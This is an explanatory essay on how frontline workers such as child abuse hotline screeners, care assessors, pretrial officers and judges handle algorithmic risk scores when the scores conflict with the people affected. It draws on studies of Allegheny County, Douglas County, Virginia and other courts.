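# When frontline workers follow an algorithm against the people they serve

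## The worker between the system and the person

Government agencies, hospitals, insurers and employers use software to score, rank and classify the people they deal with. An employee, such as a nurse, judge, child welfare screener, care assessor or warehouse supervisor, usually applies the result or passes it on, and hears about it when the person concerned thinks it is wrong. Organisations that run such software commonly give the assurance that a human makes the final decision, an arrangement that engineers call a human in the loop (laws differ on what the human must do). The value of that assurance depends on what the employee does when the software's result conflicts with what the person tells or shows them.

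An Arkansas state program had been paying for 56 hours of home help a week for Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair. In 2016 an assessor visited, asked about bathing, eating and mood, typed the answers into a computer and told Dobbs that the new figure was 32 hours, though Dobbs's condition had not improved. Dobbs pleaded that this was not enough, but an algorithm that the state had recently approved now set the hours, not the assessor. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who successfully sued Arkansas over the algorithm, recalls in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that thousands of residents lost hours and that the state had not projected how large the cuts would be. WBUR's *States use algorithms to determine who gets at-home care through Medicaid* (2025) reports that many states still use algorithms from private contractors to decide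 who gets care at home under Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes.

These cases involve a system, a frontline worker and an affected person. The system is the software and the rules that attach consequences to its output. The frontline worker is an employee who deals with the affected person, or with that person's file, and applies or reports the output. The affected person is whoever the decision concerns, such as a patient, defendant, parent or benefit claimant. A dispute arises when the output and the affected person's account or stated wish support different decisions. The worker may agree with the output, the person or neither.

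### How the output arrives and what the worker can do with it

A score without a recommendation leaves the worker the most discretion. On the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports to investigate. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), they have the caller's information and a single score that uses hundreds of items from public records to estimate the risk to the children. But the county's guidelines strongly encourage an investigation for the highest scores, which brings the score closer to a default, a decision that takes effect unless a worker acts to change it.

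Other outputs come closer to a decision. An alert marks one case for immediate attention, as when hospital software flags a deteriorating patient. A recommendation proposes a course of action. A binding classification comes closest, since the worker records it but cannot change it. Australia assigns home care to older people this way. Yesil (2026) reports in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* that a Senate committee has called for immediate changes to the law so that human assessors can override the result.

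Where the rules allow any discretion, the worker can accept the output or override it in either direction. A less visible option is to change the inputs until the system gives the answer the worker wants. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena et al., 2021) documents this at an American child welfare agency. The state requires caseworkers there to complete an assessment of each foster child's mental health needs, called CANS, and uses the scores to set the foster parents' pay. When foster parents complain that the rate is too low, the caseworker rescores the child as needier to raise it. Of 20 staff members interviewed, 18 were frustrated by how little discretion the tool left them, and half said that new caseworkers learn to game it from their colleagues.

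The foster parent wins that dispute, but it is less clear that the child benefits. The inflated answers are supposed to describe the child's mental health, and one supervisor told the researchers that children were "being exploited for payment." Even without manipulation, the tool creates a perverse incentive, because a foster parent who helps a child recover earns less at the next assessment. In the agency's data, each case with inflated answers looks like a caseworker following the tool.

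Workers can also take a disagreement with the algorithm to a supervisor. *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare* (2022) cites earlier research in which frontline workers sought a supervisor's approval to override an algorithmic decision that they considered incorrect. Under such an arrangement, workers need to talk to their boss only when they want to override the algorithm. Workers can also refuse to use the output, often without saying so. The child protection staff whom Gillingham (2014) studied in Queensland, Australia, completed a family risk tool but did not use it to make decisions, because they saw it as "just another form to fill in."

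### What the affected person may be asserting

People object to a system's output for different reasons, and a worker has different grounds for believing or doubting each kind of objection. Some people state a fact that the system lacks. In 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams after facial recognition software matched him to the suspect in an indecent exposure case. iHeart's *Black Man Wrongfully Jailed After NYPD Facial Recognition Error* (2025) recounts that the victim had described a man of about 5'6" and 160 pounds, while Williams is 6'2" and weighs 230. When Williams said "That's not me," a detective replied that of course he would say so, and police filed charges the next day without checking his alibi with his employer. The software was not the only evidence, because the victim had also picked Williams out of a photo lineup, but police could have tested his objection by measuring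 him and calling his employer.

A need is harder to check. When Dobbs told the assessor that 32 hours would not be enough, no record could settle the matter, because the answer depends on what sort of life the state should pay for. A wish or a refusal raises a different problem, because an assessor could believe it and still conclude that the program's rules gave it no weight. Dobbs also wrote, for example, that living in an institution would be a "nightmare," which nobody could know better than Dobbs.

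The distinction affects how relevant evidence about accuracy is. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites a long line of head-to-head comparisons in which statistical predictions typically match or beat those of human experts. This evidence challenges the common assumption that a worker who meets the affected person learns things no model can capture, and it gives workers a good reason to hesitate before trusting a hunch about what will happen. It has some bearing on claims of need when those claims rest on forecasts, but almost none on a refusal, because a person who declines a service is not making a prediction that a better model could correct.

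### Discretion and automation bias

The standard account of such workers, Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), predates the software. Lipsky grouped teachers, police officers, welfare workers and lower-court judges together as public employees who deal with citizens directly and have wide discretion over benefits and punishments. He argued that their decisions, and the routines and shortcuts they invent to manage their work, effectively become public policy. Legislatures and senior officials set benefit levels and eligibility categories, but police officers on the street still decide whom to arrest.

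Lipsky argues that discretion survives attempts to abolish it partly because the work is too complicated to write down in full. A police officer cannot carry instructions for every hostile encounter. The public also wants workers to respond to individual circumstances, with compassion as well as impartiality, and no fixed procedure provides both. Discretion also supports workers' self-regard and encourages clients to believe that their well-being depends on the workers, which helps make the welfare state legitimate to both groups. Adding rules may not help a manager much, because when rules are voluminous and contradictory, workers have to choose which ones to enforce.

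The worker is still not necessarily the affected person's ally. The workers Lipsky describes have too many cases and too few resources, so they process people in batches, and at worst they fall back on favouritism and stereotypes. Their clients usually cannot go elsewhere, and may be ignored if they wait politely, but demanding attention risks antagonising the worker. These problems matter for any proposal to fix an unfair algorithm by handing the decision back to the front line.

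Lipsky also wrote that society was not prepared "to abandon decisions about people and discretionary intervention to machines and programmed formats." In 2016, Arkansas did roughly that with decisions about home care hours. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), drawing on 2002 work by Bovens and Zouridis, describes how discretion then moves from the official at the desk to the people who design the system. The official could soften a rule for one person, but softening a coded rule means redesigning the system for everyone. The paper argues that requiring human oversight does not remove this asymmetry.

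Workers who can override an algorithm may ration their overrides. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model overrides as a limited stock that a worker uses over a fixed period, saving some for cases where departing from the recommendation would do the most good. In their data, override rates peak on Mondays and early in the fiscal year. If the model is right, two people with equally good objections can get different answers because they came on different days.

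Workers may also yield because they trust the machine too much. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, even against other evidence. The term comes from aviation research in the 1990s by Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center. Skitka's report to NASA on that research, *Automation*, separates omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it, from commission errors, in which people follow a wrong directive without verifying it or despite contrary information. In one experiment in the report, students in a simulated cockpit followed an average of 3.92 out of 6 wrong directives, although they knew that the instruments contradicting the aid were always accurate. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*,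 a review of the field, concludes that both experts and novices show the bias and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

Automation bias can explain a frontline worker's decision only if the worker had the power to decide otherwise and would have done so without the machine's output. The explanation is easy to overuse because the information contradicting the system often comes from the person affected, and a decision against that person can look like deference to the machine. The Arkansas assessor had no authority to set the hours, so the assessor's trust in the computer, high or low, doesn't explain the outcome. The detective's reply to Williams suggests distrust of suspects at least as much as faith in software.

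### Why agreement rates mislead

The usual evidence on how much workers defer is the agreement rate, the share of all cases in which the final decision matches the tool's output. It is a poor guide because it includes cases in which the worker would have reached the same answer alone. If an office handles 1,000 cases and the worker would have reached the tool's answer anyway in 900 of them, only the other 100 can show whether the worker defers.

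| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where worker and tool agree independently | 900 | 900 |
| Disagreements in which the worker yields | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Agreement rate | 98% | 91% |
| Share of disagreements decided for the system | 80% | 10% |

Both offices report agreement above 90% between workers and the tool, but they handle disagreements differently. Workers in Office A follow the tool in four out of five disagreements, while those in Office B overrule it in nine out of ten.

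Let b be the share of cases in which worker and tool would agree independently, and s the share of the remaining cases in which the worker yields to the tool. If workers never abandon an answer that they and the tool share, the agreement rate is A = b + (1 − b)s, and so s = (A − b)/(1 − b). We can infer very little about s from the agreement rate without knowing b. In Office B, b is 90%, so an agreement rate of 91% means that workers yielded in 10% of disagreements. If b had been 50%, the same agreement rate would mean that they yielded in 82%.

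To find b, somebody has to learn what the worker would have decided without the tool. Laboratory researchers do this by asking participants. In the experiment reported in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), participants answered a logic question, saw the AI's advice, and then answered again. The researchers could therefore compute an "agreement fraction" over all decisions and a "switch fraction" over the decisions where the participant had at first disagreed with the AI. Working offices seldom record a worker's answer before the worker sees the tool's advice.

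The alternative is to withhold the output at random, as Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues did in Dane County, Wisconsin (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2024). A formula there recommends either cash bail or release on a signature. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge did not see it, and in 75.5% when the judge did. The second figure alone would overstate the formula's influence, because most decisions matched even when the judge did not see the recommendation. By the equation above, the judge yielded, on balance, in about 19% of disagreements.

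Even this measure compares the worker with the tool and leaves out the affected person. Workers in Office B are so independent that the tool prevails in only a tenth of its disagreements with them. Suppose that 150 of the 1,000 people affected object to the output, and that in 100 of those cases the worker hears the objection and still agrees with the tool unprompted. Those 100 people lose, but their cases are counted among the 900 agreements, where nobody looks for conflict. Even if the other 50 people all win, the tool has prevailed in two thirds of the disputes with the people affected.

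Researchers can rarely do this calculation with real numbers, because few datasets record what the affected person said. The Dane County figures compare the judge's decision with the formula's recommendation but don't include what the defendant asked for. In child welfare, caseworkers write the notes on their meetings with families, so a parent's objection is recorded in the words of the official who may have rejected it. Most studies therefore compare the worker's decision with the tool's recommendation, and an override doesn't necessarily mean that the person got what they wanted.

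A worker's power to depart from an algorithm's recommendation probably does sometimes help the person it concerns. The Dane County judge, who could see the formula's recommendation, departed from it in 232 cases. In 162 of them, the judge chose release on a signature where the formula had recommended cash bail, a change most defendants would welcome. Overrides went the other way in the federal system that supervises people after a conviction. Officers there can override a risk score when they think it misses something about the individual, and *Risk Assessment Overrides* found that nearly all of their overrides moved the person into a higher risk category.

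## Child abuse hotlines in Pennsylvania and Colorado

When somebody reports a family to a child abuse hotline in the United States, a screener decides whether the county should investigate. An investigation brings an official into the home and can end with a court removing the children. Wrongly closing a report can leave a child in danger. A 2021 survey by the American Civil Liberties Union, cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), found that 26 states had considered using predictive analytics in child welfare. Researchers have studied screeners in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, for a decade. In Douglas County, Colorado, researchers obtained recordings of the meetings where caseworkers discuss the algorithm's scores.

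### From the call to the score

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse, but the county can choose whether to investigate reports of neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. The software's score can affect the decision to investigate only for this second group, which made up 79% of reports in 2017, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

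The screener records the caller's allegations and may also call the child's school or doctor. The screener then looks up the people in the household in the county's Data Warehouse, which links records from child welfare, the courts, the jail and other public services. Before August 2016, screeners had to make sense of these records themselves, with little guidance, and the county could not check whether they had looked at them. Since then, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has condensed the records into a score from 1 to 20.

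For each child in the home, the tool estimates the probability that a court will order the child's removal within two years if the county investigates. It does not use race as an input. The tool converts the probability into one of 20 ranked bands, and the screener sees only the highest score in the household. The original version also predicted whether somebody would report the family again, and displayed the higher of the two scores. The county dropped the re-report prediction because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

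The software sets a default decision for high and low scores. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) gives the current rules. If the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the household, the screener sees the words "High Risk Protocol" instead of a number, and the software preselects an investigation. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, it preselects closing the report. Supervisors can override both defaults and regularly do. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) explains that closing a high-risk report requires a supervisor's explicit approval, while investigating a low-risk one does not.

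The thresholds have changed over the years, and the low-risk default at first covered only 4% of reports. In October 2026, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* still described the tool as in use.

### How often screeners follow the default

Between December 2016 and November 2018, screeners and their supervisors investigated 61% of the reports that the software had marked for automatic investigation and closed the other 39%. They also investigated 31% of the reports with the lowest scores. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services described this as a "considerable lack of concurrence" and said that it would try to find out why screeners disagreed with the software. In the same document, the department said that the tool had few, if any, bad side effects, partly because workers were willing to use their own discretion.

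The 61% agreement rate includes many families whom screeners would have investigated anyway. De-Arteaga and colleagues provide a baseline in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They calculated scores for reports that came in before the tool existed, and found that screeners had investigated 58% of those that would have crossed the automatic threshold. After the launch, screeners investigated 71% of such reports. If the two sets of reports were otherwise alike, the equation for the share of disagreements in which the worker yields gives (0.71 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), so on balance screeners gave way in about 31% of the cases they would otherwise have closed. The estimate is rough, partly because a software fault kept the automatic label off some reports that should have carried it.

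That fault created a natural experiment. Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the calculation could omit, for example, a family's earlier contact with child welfare. Screeners did not know about the fault, but they could still open the correct records. De-Arteaga and colleagues recomputed the scores and found that most were equal or close to those displayed. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of the families whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the rest. They investigated 66% of all families with the automatic label, and 57% of families who had the label by mistake.

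Blind deference to the score cannot explain these results, because it would have led screeners to treat families with the same displayed score alike. The results also do not prove that screeners noticed errors, since someone who reads a long and worrying history will want to investigate whatever score is displayed. The screeners' choices do seem to have been sensible, because investigators, who never see the score, opened a case for more than half of the underscored families in the 11–15 band and for only 15% of the others. But most families that got the automatic label by mistake were still investigated.

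Screeners were also more likely to correct errors that made a family look safe than errors that made it look dangerous. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared families with the same displayed score, adjusting for the details of each report. Screeners were about 12 percentage points more likely to investigate when the score was too low than when it was correct, but only about 4 points less likely to when it was too high. The paper suggests that staff worry more about missing a child in danger than about investigating unnecessarily. This is understandable, but the burden of an inflated score then falls mostly on the family.

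The paper is mainly about screeners' experience. It covers 28,736 reports and 76 screeners, of whom 11 had worked there both before and after the tool arrived (senior) and 16 had joined later (junior). The rest were temporary staff. Junior screeners, who learned the job with the tool, followed its score slightly more closely. Each additional point went with a rise of about 1.1 percentage points in the chance that a junior screener would investigate, compared with about 0.8 for a senior one. But at an average score of 13, the paper's estimates imply that junior screeners were about 6 percentage points less likely to investigate than senior colleagues with a similar report. Supervisors said that they sometimes give complex cases to experienced staff, which could explain part of that gap. Cheng and Chouldechova found no clear difference between the groups in how well they compensated for the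 faulty scores.

### Racial disparities with and without the tool

About half of Allegheny County's reports involve a Black child, although only 13.5% of its residents are Black. Two research teams have studied how the tool affects this disparity, and their main findings seem to conflict. One team found that workers' decisions had smaller racial disparities than the tool's recommendations. The other found that using the tool reduced the racial disparities in workers' decisions.

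The finding in the workers' favour comes from a 2022 paper by Cheng and colleagues (a different Cheng). The county then sent the researchers better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, reran every calculation. They compared what workers did with what would have happened if the tool had decided alone.

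| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Following the hypothetical tool would have meant investigating 58% of all children, many more than the workers did, so the comparison is not exact. But the tool's gap is still wider than the workers' under a stricter cut-off that counts only children labelled for automatic investigation. That label covered 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children, a gap of 11.7 points.

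The new data also reversed the result on accuracy. The original paper found the tool 4.5 points more accurate than the workers, but in the corrected analysis the workers were 2 points more accurate. Stapleton and colleagues now think that these data do not support a clear conclusion about accuracy. Accuracy was also measured against the outcomes that the tool predicts, which are not necessarily the ones that screeners are trying to prevent.

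Rittenhouse and colleagues compared workers who had the tool with workers who did not yet have it, using 79,725 discretionary reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, a report involving a Black child was 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than one involving only white children. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points overall, with a sharp drop in the first year that was later partly reversed. Among the highest-scoring reports, the gap fell by 6 points, or about 65%, and the improvement lasted. The researchers also estimate that the tool cut the racial gap in home removals by 1.7 points, though this result is only weakly significant. Two of the three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, belonged to the team that built the tool.

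Both findings can be true because they use different baselines. Stapleton and colleagues compare the hotline with a fully automated one, which the county never planned, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compare it with the hotline before 2016. Their estimates of the gap once workers had the tool are close, at 7.1 and roughly 7.6 points, but their estimates of the earlier gap differ more, at 7.8 and 10.9 points. Stapleton and colleagues' data start only in 2015 and count children rather than reports, which may account for some of the difference. The claim that the tool made the hotline fairer therefore depends heavily on the choice of baseline.

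The racial gap can also narrow without fewer investigations of Black families. Screeners had been closing more of the high-scoring reports about white children than about Black children, and the default made it harder to close them. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that investigations of families above the automatic threshold rose for both races, slightly more for white children. "It's not decreasing the impact among Black families," Logan Stapleton said in a news investigation published by the Pulitzer Center. The table supports this, since the rate for Black children barely changed.

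A randomised trial in Larimer County, Colorado, gives cleaner evidence about a similar tool. Because reports were assigned at random, other reforms cannot easily explain differences between the groups. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, found that access to the tool's score narrowed the racial gap in investigations among low-risk children. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, access also reduced hospital admissions for child injuries. But only 4% of the children in Larimer's system are Black, so the racial result is based on few families.

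### Inside the Douglas County meetings

All of these studies infer what workers were thinking from what they decided. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) also draws on recordings of what workers said. Douglas County sorts its reports in team meetings, and when it introduced a risk-scoring tool, it randomly chose which teams could see the score. The tool was developed with a research centre in Auckland whose co-director also led the work on Allegheny's tool. The county filmed 52 meetings. The 41 usable recordings cover 207 reports, only some of which went to teams that could see the score.

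The tool used 460 items of data to score, again from 1 to 20, how likely a child was to be removed from home within two years. Even a score of 20 meant only a 35% chance. A team went through the family's history, read the new report, discussed it and reached a provisional decision before looking up the score. The whole process took 12 minutes on average.

When the score agreed with the team's decision, the team moved on, and Eiermann and colleagues found no instance of a caseworker questioning it. Caseworkers ignored scores in the middle of the scale, which one of them called "useless," because they had to choose between investigating and closing, and a score such as 12 didn't favor either. When the score contradicted them, they usually explained it away. This looks a little like selective adherence, which means following advice mainly when it fits what one already believes.

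Some of the caseworkers' explanations were sound. The tool did not use the new report, so it could not account for a fresh injury or a divorce that had set off a parent's drinking. Other explanations were guesses, such as the assumption that a parent's criminal record raised the score. The Douglas tool did not use parents' criminal records. Caseworkers had received three hours of training, and some admitted they had not read the materials. In one meeting, a team closed a neglect report with a score of 19, reasoning that nothing suggested the boy was malnourished, he had soap to wash with, and he had eventually got home from school that day.

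The researchers found no statistically significant link between score and decision (a logistic regression coefficient of −0.02, with a standard error of 0.04). With so few reports, the estimate is imprecise and does not rule out that ten extra points on the scale raise the odds of an investigation by nearly 80%. The lack of a visible link is still surprising, because scores and decisions would be expected to correlate even if nobody looked at the score, as long as the tool and the caseworkers were judging the same risk. In Douglas County, they may have been judging different risks.

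The transcripts are better evidence than the regression, and they contain only two decisions that a score changed. In one, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked crucial details. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker urged colleagues to take the uncertainty more seriously, pointing to cuts that might have been scratches, though nobody could rule out abuse. In the other, a team had closed a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. A score of 20 made one caseworker uncomfortable, and the team messaged the colleagues on the open case to propose a joint investigation.

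Both changes were towards intervention, and no team decided to leave a family alone because of a low score. Eiermann and colleagues connect this with the larger trial that produced the recordings, in which caseworkers who saw scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports and no less likely to close low-risk ones. Caseworkers have reason to fear being blamed later if they disregard a high score, but a low score gives them little protection if a child is then hurt. One team worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision to close a report "because of the score."

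The Douglas teams deferred to the algorithm far less than Allegheny's screeners did, and procedure probably explains much of the difference. The Douglas teams had already made up their minds before they saw a score, and the score set no default. In Allegheny, a high score selects an investigation by default, and a screener needs permission to override it. The difference may also have arisen because the Douglas tool was new and the caseworkers knew that researchers were watching them. Douglas County has since updated the tool.

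### Whose account the workers believed

When the Douglas teams set a score aside, they relied mostly on the word of other professionals. Eiermann and colleagues report that caseworkers trusted statements from health workers and police officers but repeatedly questioned those of young children and of adults going through a divorce. A parent in a custody fight may gain from an accusation, and a small child may be confused. Still, this distrust meant that the child at the centre of the report, and often the parents too, started with less credibility than a police officer who might have met them once. A child's statement could nonetheless matter. One caseworker explained that a parent's drinking alone would not justify an investigation, but that a child saying the parent drove her while drunk would be different.

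Allegheny's records are consistent with a similar ranking, at least at the extremes. Rittenhouse and colleagues break down by type of reporter both the discretionary reports and those that led to an investigation. Combining the two breakdowns shows that screeners investigated about 69% of reports from the police, 51% from medical staff, 42% from relatives and 31% from anonymous callers. Credibility is not the only possible explanation, because police may come across worse situations. Reports from therapists led to an investigation only about 27% of the time, so a professional title did not guarantee a high rate of investigation.

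Interviews support the view that workers consider the software's output but don't simply obey it. *From Satisficing to Artificing* (Snow, 2021) found that frontline staff most often combined an algorithm's output with their own judgement, less often disregarded it, and rarely deferred to it. In Allegheny County, Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed screeners for a 2022 study, which the county's Department of Human Services summarises. Screeners used the allegations to form an account of what was happening in the family, and judged the score against that account. Some also felt pressure to follow the tool, or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreement required. Since nobody had told them how the tool weighed its data, some reran it with slightly altered information to find out.

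Rerunning a tool out of curiosity is fairly harmless, but caseworkers who have to use an algorithm may alter the information they enter to change the result, as foster care workers did when they rescored children to raise their carers' pay. An Allegheny screener who thinks a score is wrong can ask a supervisor to close the report, and the county can count the override. The foster care workers had much less room to disagree openly, so they changed the data instead. Studies that count overrides will therefore tend to miss resistance in agencies where workers are least free to disagree openly.

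Workers in all of these settings usually decide without hearing from the parents. Only 0.4% of the discretionary reports in Allegheny came from people reporting themselves. The screener talks to the caller and perhaps to a teacher or doctor, and reads records that other officials wrote. The main exception is that the county visits the home before deciding on about 10% of discretionary reports, usually because a child is under four.

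A researcher who sat beside an Allegheny worker describes one such case in GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). A relative had reported a filthy house, parents using cocaine and a one-year-old left unsupervised. The visitor found a clean house, a mother who had been sober for a year and was at home full-time, and a father with a job. The father also said that he was using again, so the visit that let the parents answer the relative's accusations also produced new evidence against them.

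Most families first get a chance to respond when an investigator arrives, after screeners have used the score to help decide whether to investigate. Rittenhouse and colleagues state that nobody outside the screening process, including the investigator, sees the score. There is a good reason for this secrecy, since knowing that a family had scored 20 might bias the investigator's findings. But it also means that parents do not learn their score and cannot point out that it rests on a mistaken record or on somebody else's history. They can contest the allegation, and the investigator may believe them and close the case, but only after they have been through an investigation that the score helped to bring about.

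Keeping parents out of the screening decision may sometimes be right, since the person at risk is a child whose interests can differ from theirs. But it makes it hard to say how often families win disputes over the tool's score. When a screener closes a report despite a high score, the family gets the outcome it presumably would have wanted, but it has had no say and usually doesn't know there was a score. In discussion groups that researchers held with 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and agency administrators, participants wanted affected families to have more of a say in how such tools are used. In its 2024 summary, the county reported this request and wrote that the participants' concerns about the tool did not appear justified.

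## Pretrial release in American courts

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually holds a hearing within days to decide whether the defendant, who is still legally innocent, waits for trial at home or in jail. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return (release on recognizance) or add conditions such as regular check-ins or electronic monitoring. The judge can also set cash bail, which keeps defendants in jail if they cannot raise the money, or order detention outright. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) reports that nearly five million defendants a year go through these hearings, which last two to five minutes. Most courts now give the judge a pretrial risk assessment, a formula that uses records of past cases to estimate how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again.

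On a child abuse hotline, a high score counts against the family, and the parents' best hope is that the screener disagrees with it. In bail hearings, however, the formula usually recommends release, which nearly all defendants want, so a judge who overrides it is often going against the defendant's wishes as well.

### From the jail interview to the recommendation

All 35 of Virginia's pretrial agencies use the same formula, the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument. Their officers interview defendants before the first hearing and supervise some of them after release. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in or around pretrial systems, 48 of them in Virginia, and observed the work in eight jurisdictions.

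Suppose police in Virginia arrest a man for a nonviolent felony. He does odd jobs for about 25 hours a week, and he went through drug treatment ten years ago. At the jail, a pretrial officer asks about his work and drug use and checks state records for his criminal history. Each risk factor carries points, and the total determines his risk level. A grid called the Praxis then combines the risk level with the type of charge to produce a recommendation to release or detain him.

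The arithmetic is simple, but the officer has to decide what to enter. The state's training counts people as employed if they work 20 hours a week or are the main carer for a child or relative. One officer told Riley that he applied the 20-hour rule and did not care whether the person paid tax on the earnings. A colleague in the same office required 30 hours and did not count odd jobs. Whether the man in the example counts as employed therefore depends on which of them interviews him.

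His drug treatment raises a similar problem. The state's manual lists treatment "in the past" as a possible sign of a history of drug abuse, without specifying how long ago. One officer looked for hard evidence such as counselling, convictions or failed tests, while an officer elsewhere relied entirely on conversation with the defendant. The officer's answers and the recommendation then go into a report for the court, which judges and prosecutors, but apparently not defence lawyers, can read before the hearing.

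### Refusing the interview

A defendant can decline to be interviewed, and he may have sensible reasons to be wary of an official who questions him in jail. But without an interview he gets no score, and Riley found that judges may interpret a missing score as a failure to cooperate. A public defender complained that a note to that effect in the file "is used against the client," although not wanting to talk to a pretrial officer has nothing to do with whether somebody will come back to court.

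Pretrial officers in one Virginia jurisdiction suspected that jail staff were reporting refusals defendants had never made, to avoid arranging interviews. Other guards asked defendants whether they wanted to talk to the agency without explaining what the interview was for. One manager took the problem to the sheriff and concluded that little could be done, partly because the jail was far from the sheriff's office and nobody was supervising these conversations. Pretrial officers can also decide that a defendant is too drunk or hostile to interview, and prosecutors and judges may later use that to justify detention.

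The designers of another formula, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), tried to avoid the interview because they considered interviews expensive and "potentially legally fraught" (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*). The PSA uses only age, criminal history and the current charge, and dozens of jurisdictions have adopted it. Defendants cannot hurt their case by refusing to answer questions, but they also have no chance to mention a job or a family. Dropping the interview does not remove all discretion, because someone still has to decide which offences in the local criminal code count as violent. Riley found that counties in one state decided this differently.

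### How pretrial officers change the result

Virginia lets officers override the recommendation if they give the court a written justification, but overrides are not supposed to exceed 15% of cases. Officers can get around the limit by leaving the recommendation unchanged and describing "mitigating/aggravating" circumstances in the report. They can also change the inputs. When a defendant was close to the line between release and detention, one officer would "go back and play with it," altering the answers on employment or drug history to see whether the recommendation changed. If it did, the officer sometimes kept the altered answers.

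Riley calls all of these overrides and classifies them along four dimensions:

- **Formality:** how far rules, policies or conventions govern the behaviour.
- **Traceability:** whether it leaves a record, and whether the record leads back to a particular officer.
- **Observability:** who can see it, such as the judge or the public.
- **Enforceability:** whether it breaks an explicit rule.

A written override in Virginia leaves a formal record, and the court can read the reasons. If the officer instead changes the man's answer from unemployed to employed, the judge sees an ordinary recommendation to release him. Changing the answer may not break a rule, since the two officers in that one office could not agree on what counted as employment. A state that tightens its limit on formal overrides may therefore lead officers to change answers more often instead.

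The taxonomy leaves out motive and direction because officers with the same worry can do opposite things. One officer feared that homeless heroin users would die and overrode recommendations to release them, while another might recommend release with drug counselling. Some officers were protecting themselves. One would not recommend bond for people accused of child sex offences because of "the optics of the charge." Another said that in a rape case it was better to recommend detention and "let the judge override me," so that nobody could blame the pretrial agency for a later crime. One agency printed a disclaimer on every report saying that the recommendation was automatic and did not reflect anybody's professional opinion.

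Other officers thought that nobody should override the formula at all, and one overrode it so freely that the state asked him about it, though it never sanctioned him. Riley does not count how often overrides went each way. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, do so for a large mid-Atlantic city, where officers need a supervisor's approval to recommend an override. Officers there recommended overrides in about 8% of cases, nearly all of them to detain, in line with the federal officers' overrides described earlier. Officers may be more lenient when they quietly change the formula's inputs, but override counts don't include those changes.

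### Which way judges depart from the advice

A single override rate doesn't distinguish judges who release people against the formula's advice from those who jail people against it. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges overrode 18% of recommendations overall. Out of every 1,000 people, they detained roughly 100 whom the formula recommended releasing and released somewhat more than 80 whom it recommended detaining. Judges look more lenient if the rates are compared instead, because they overrode about 12% of recommendations to release and more than half of those to detain. The formula recommended release for about 84% of defendants, so the lower rate applied to many more people.

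Other courts are very different. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) examined 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. The city's formula estimates only whether people will return to court, and it recommended release on recognizance in 88% of the arraignments. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the PSA in four Utah counties, where judges make the first decision from the file, without a hearing. The table compares these courts with the mid-Atlantic city and Dane County, Wisconsin. The percentages for Dane County and Utah are calculated from the counts in the two trials and cover only cases where the judge saw the recommendation.

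| Court | Formula recommends release: judge is harsher | Formula advises against release: judge is more lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County | 11% | 48% |
| Mid-Atlantic city | 12% | over 50% |
| New York City, misdemeanours | 17% | 25% |
| New York City, nonviolent felonies | 49% | 11% |
| New York City, violent felonies | 70% | 4% |
| Utah | 72% | 16% |

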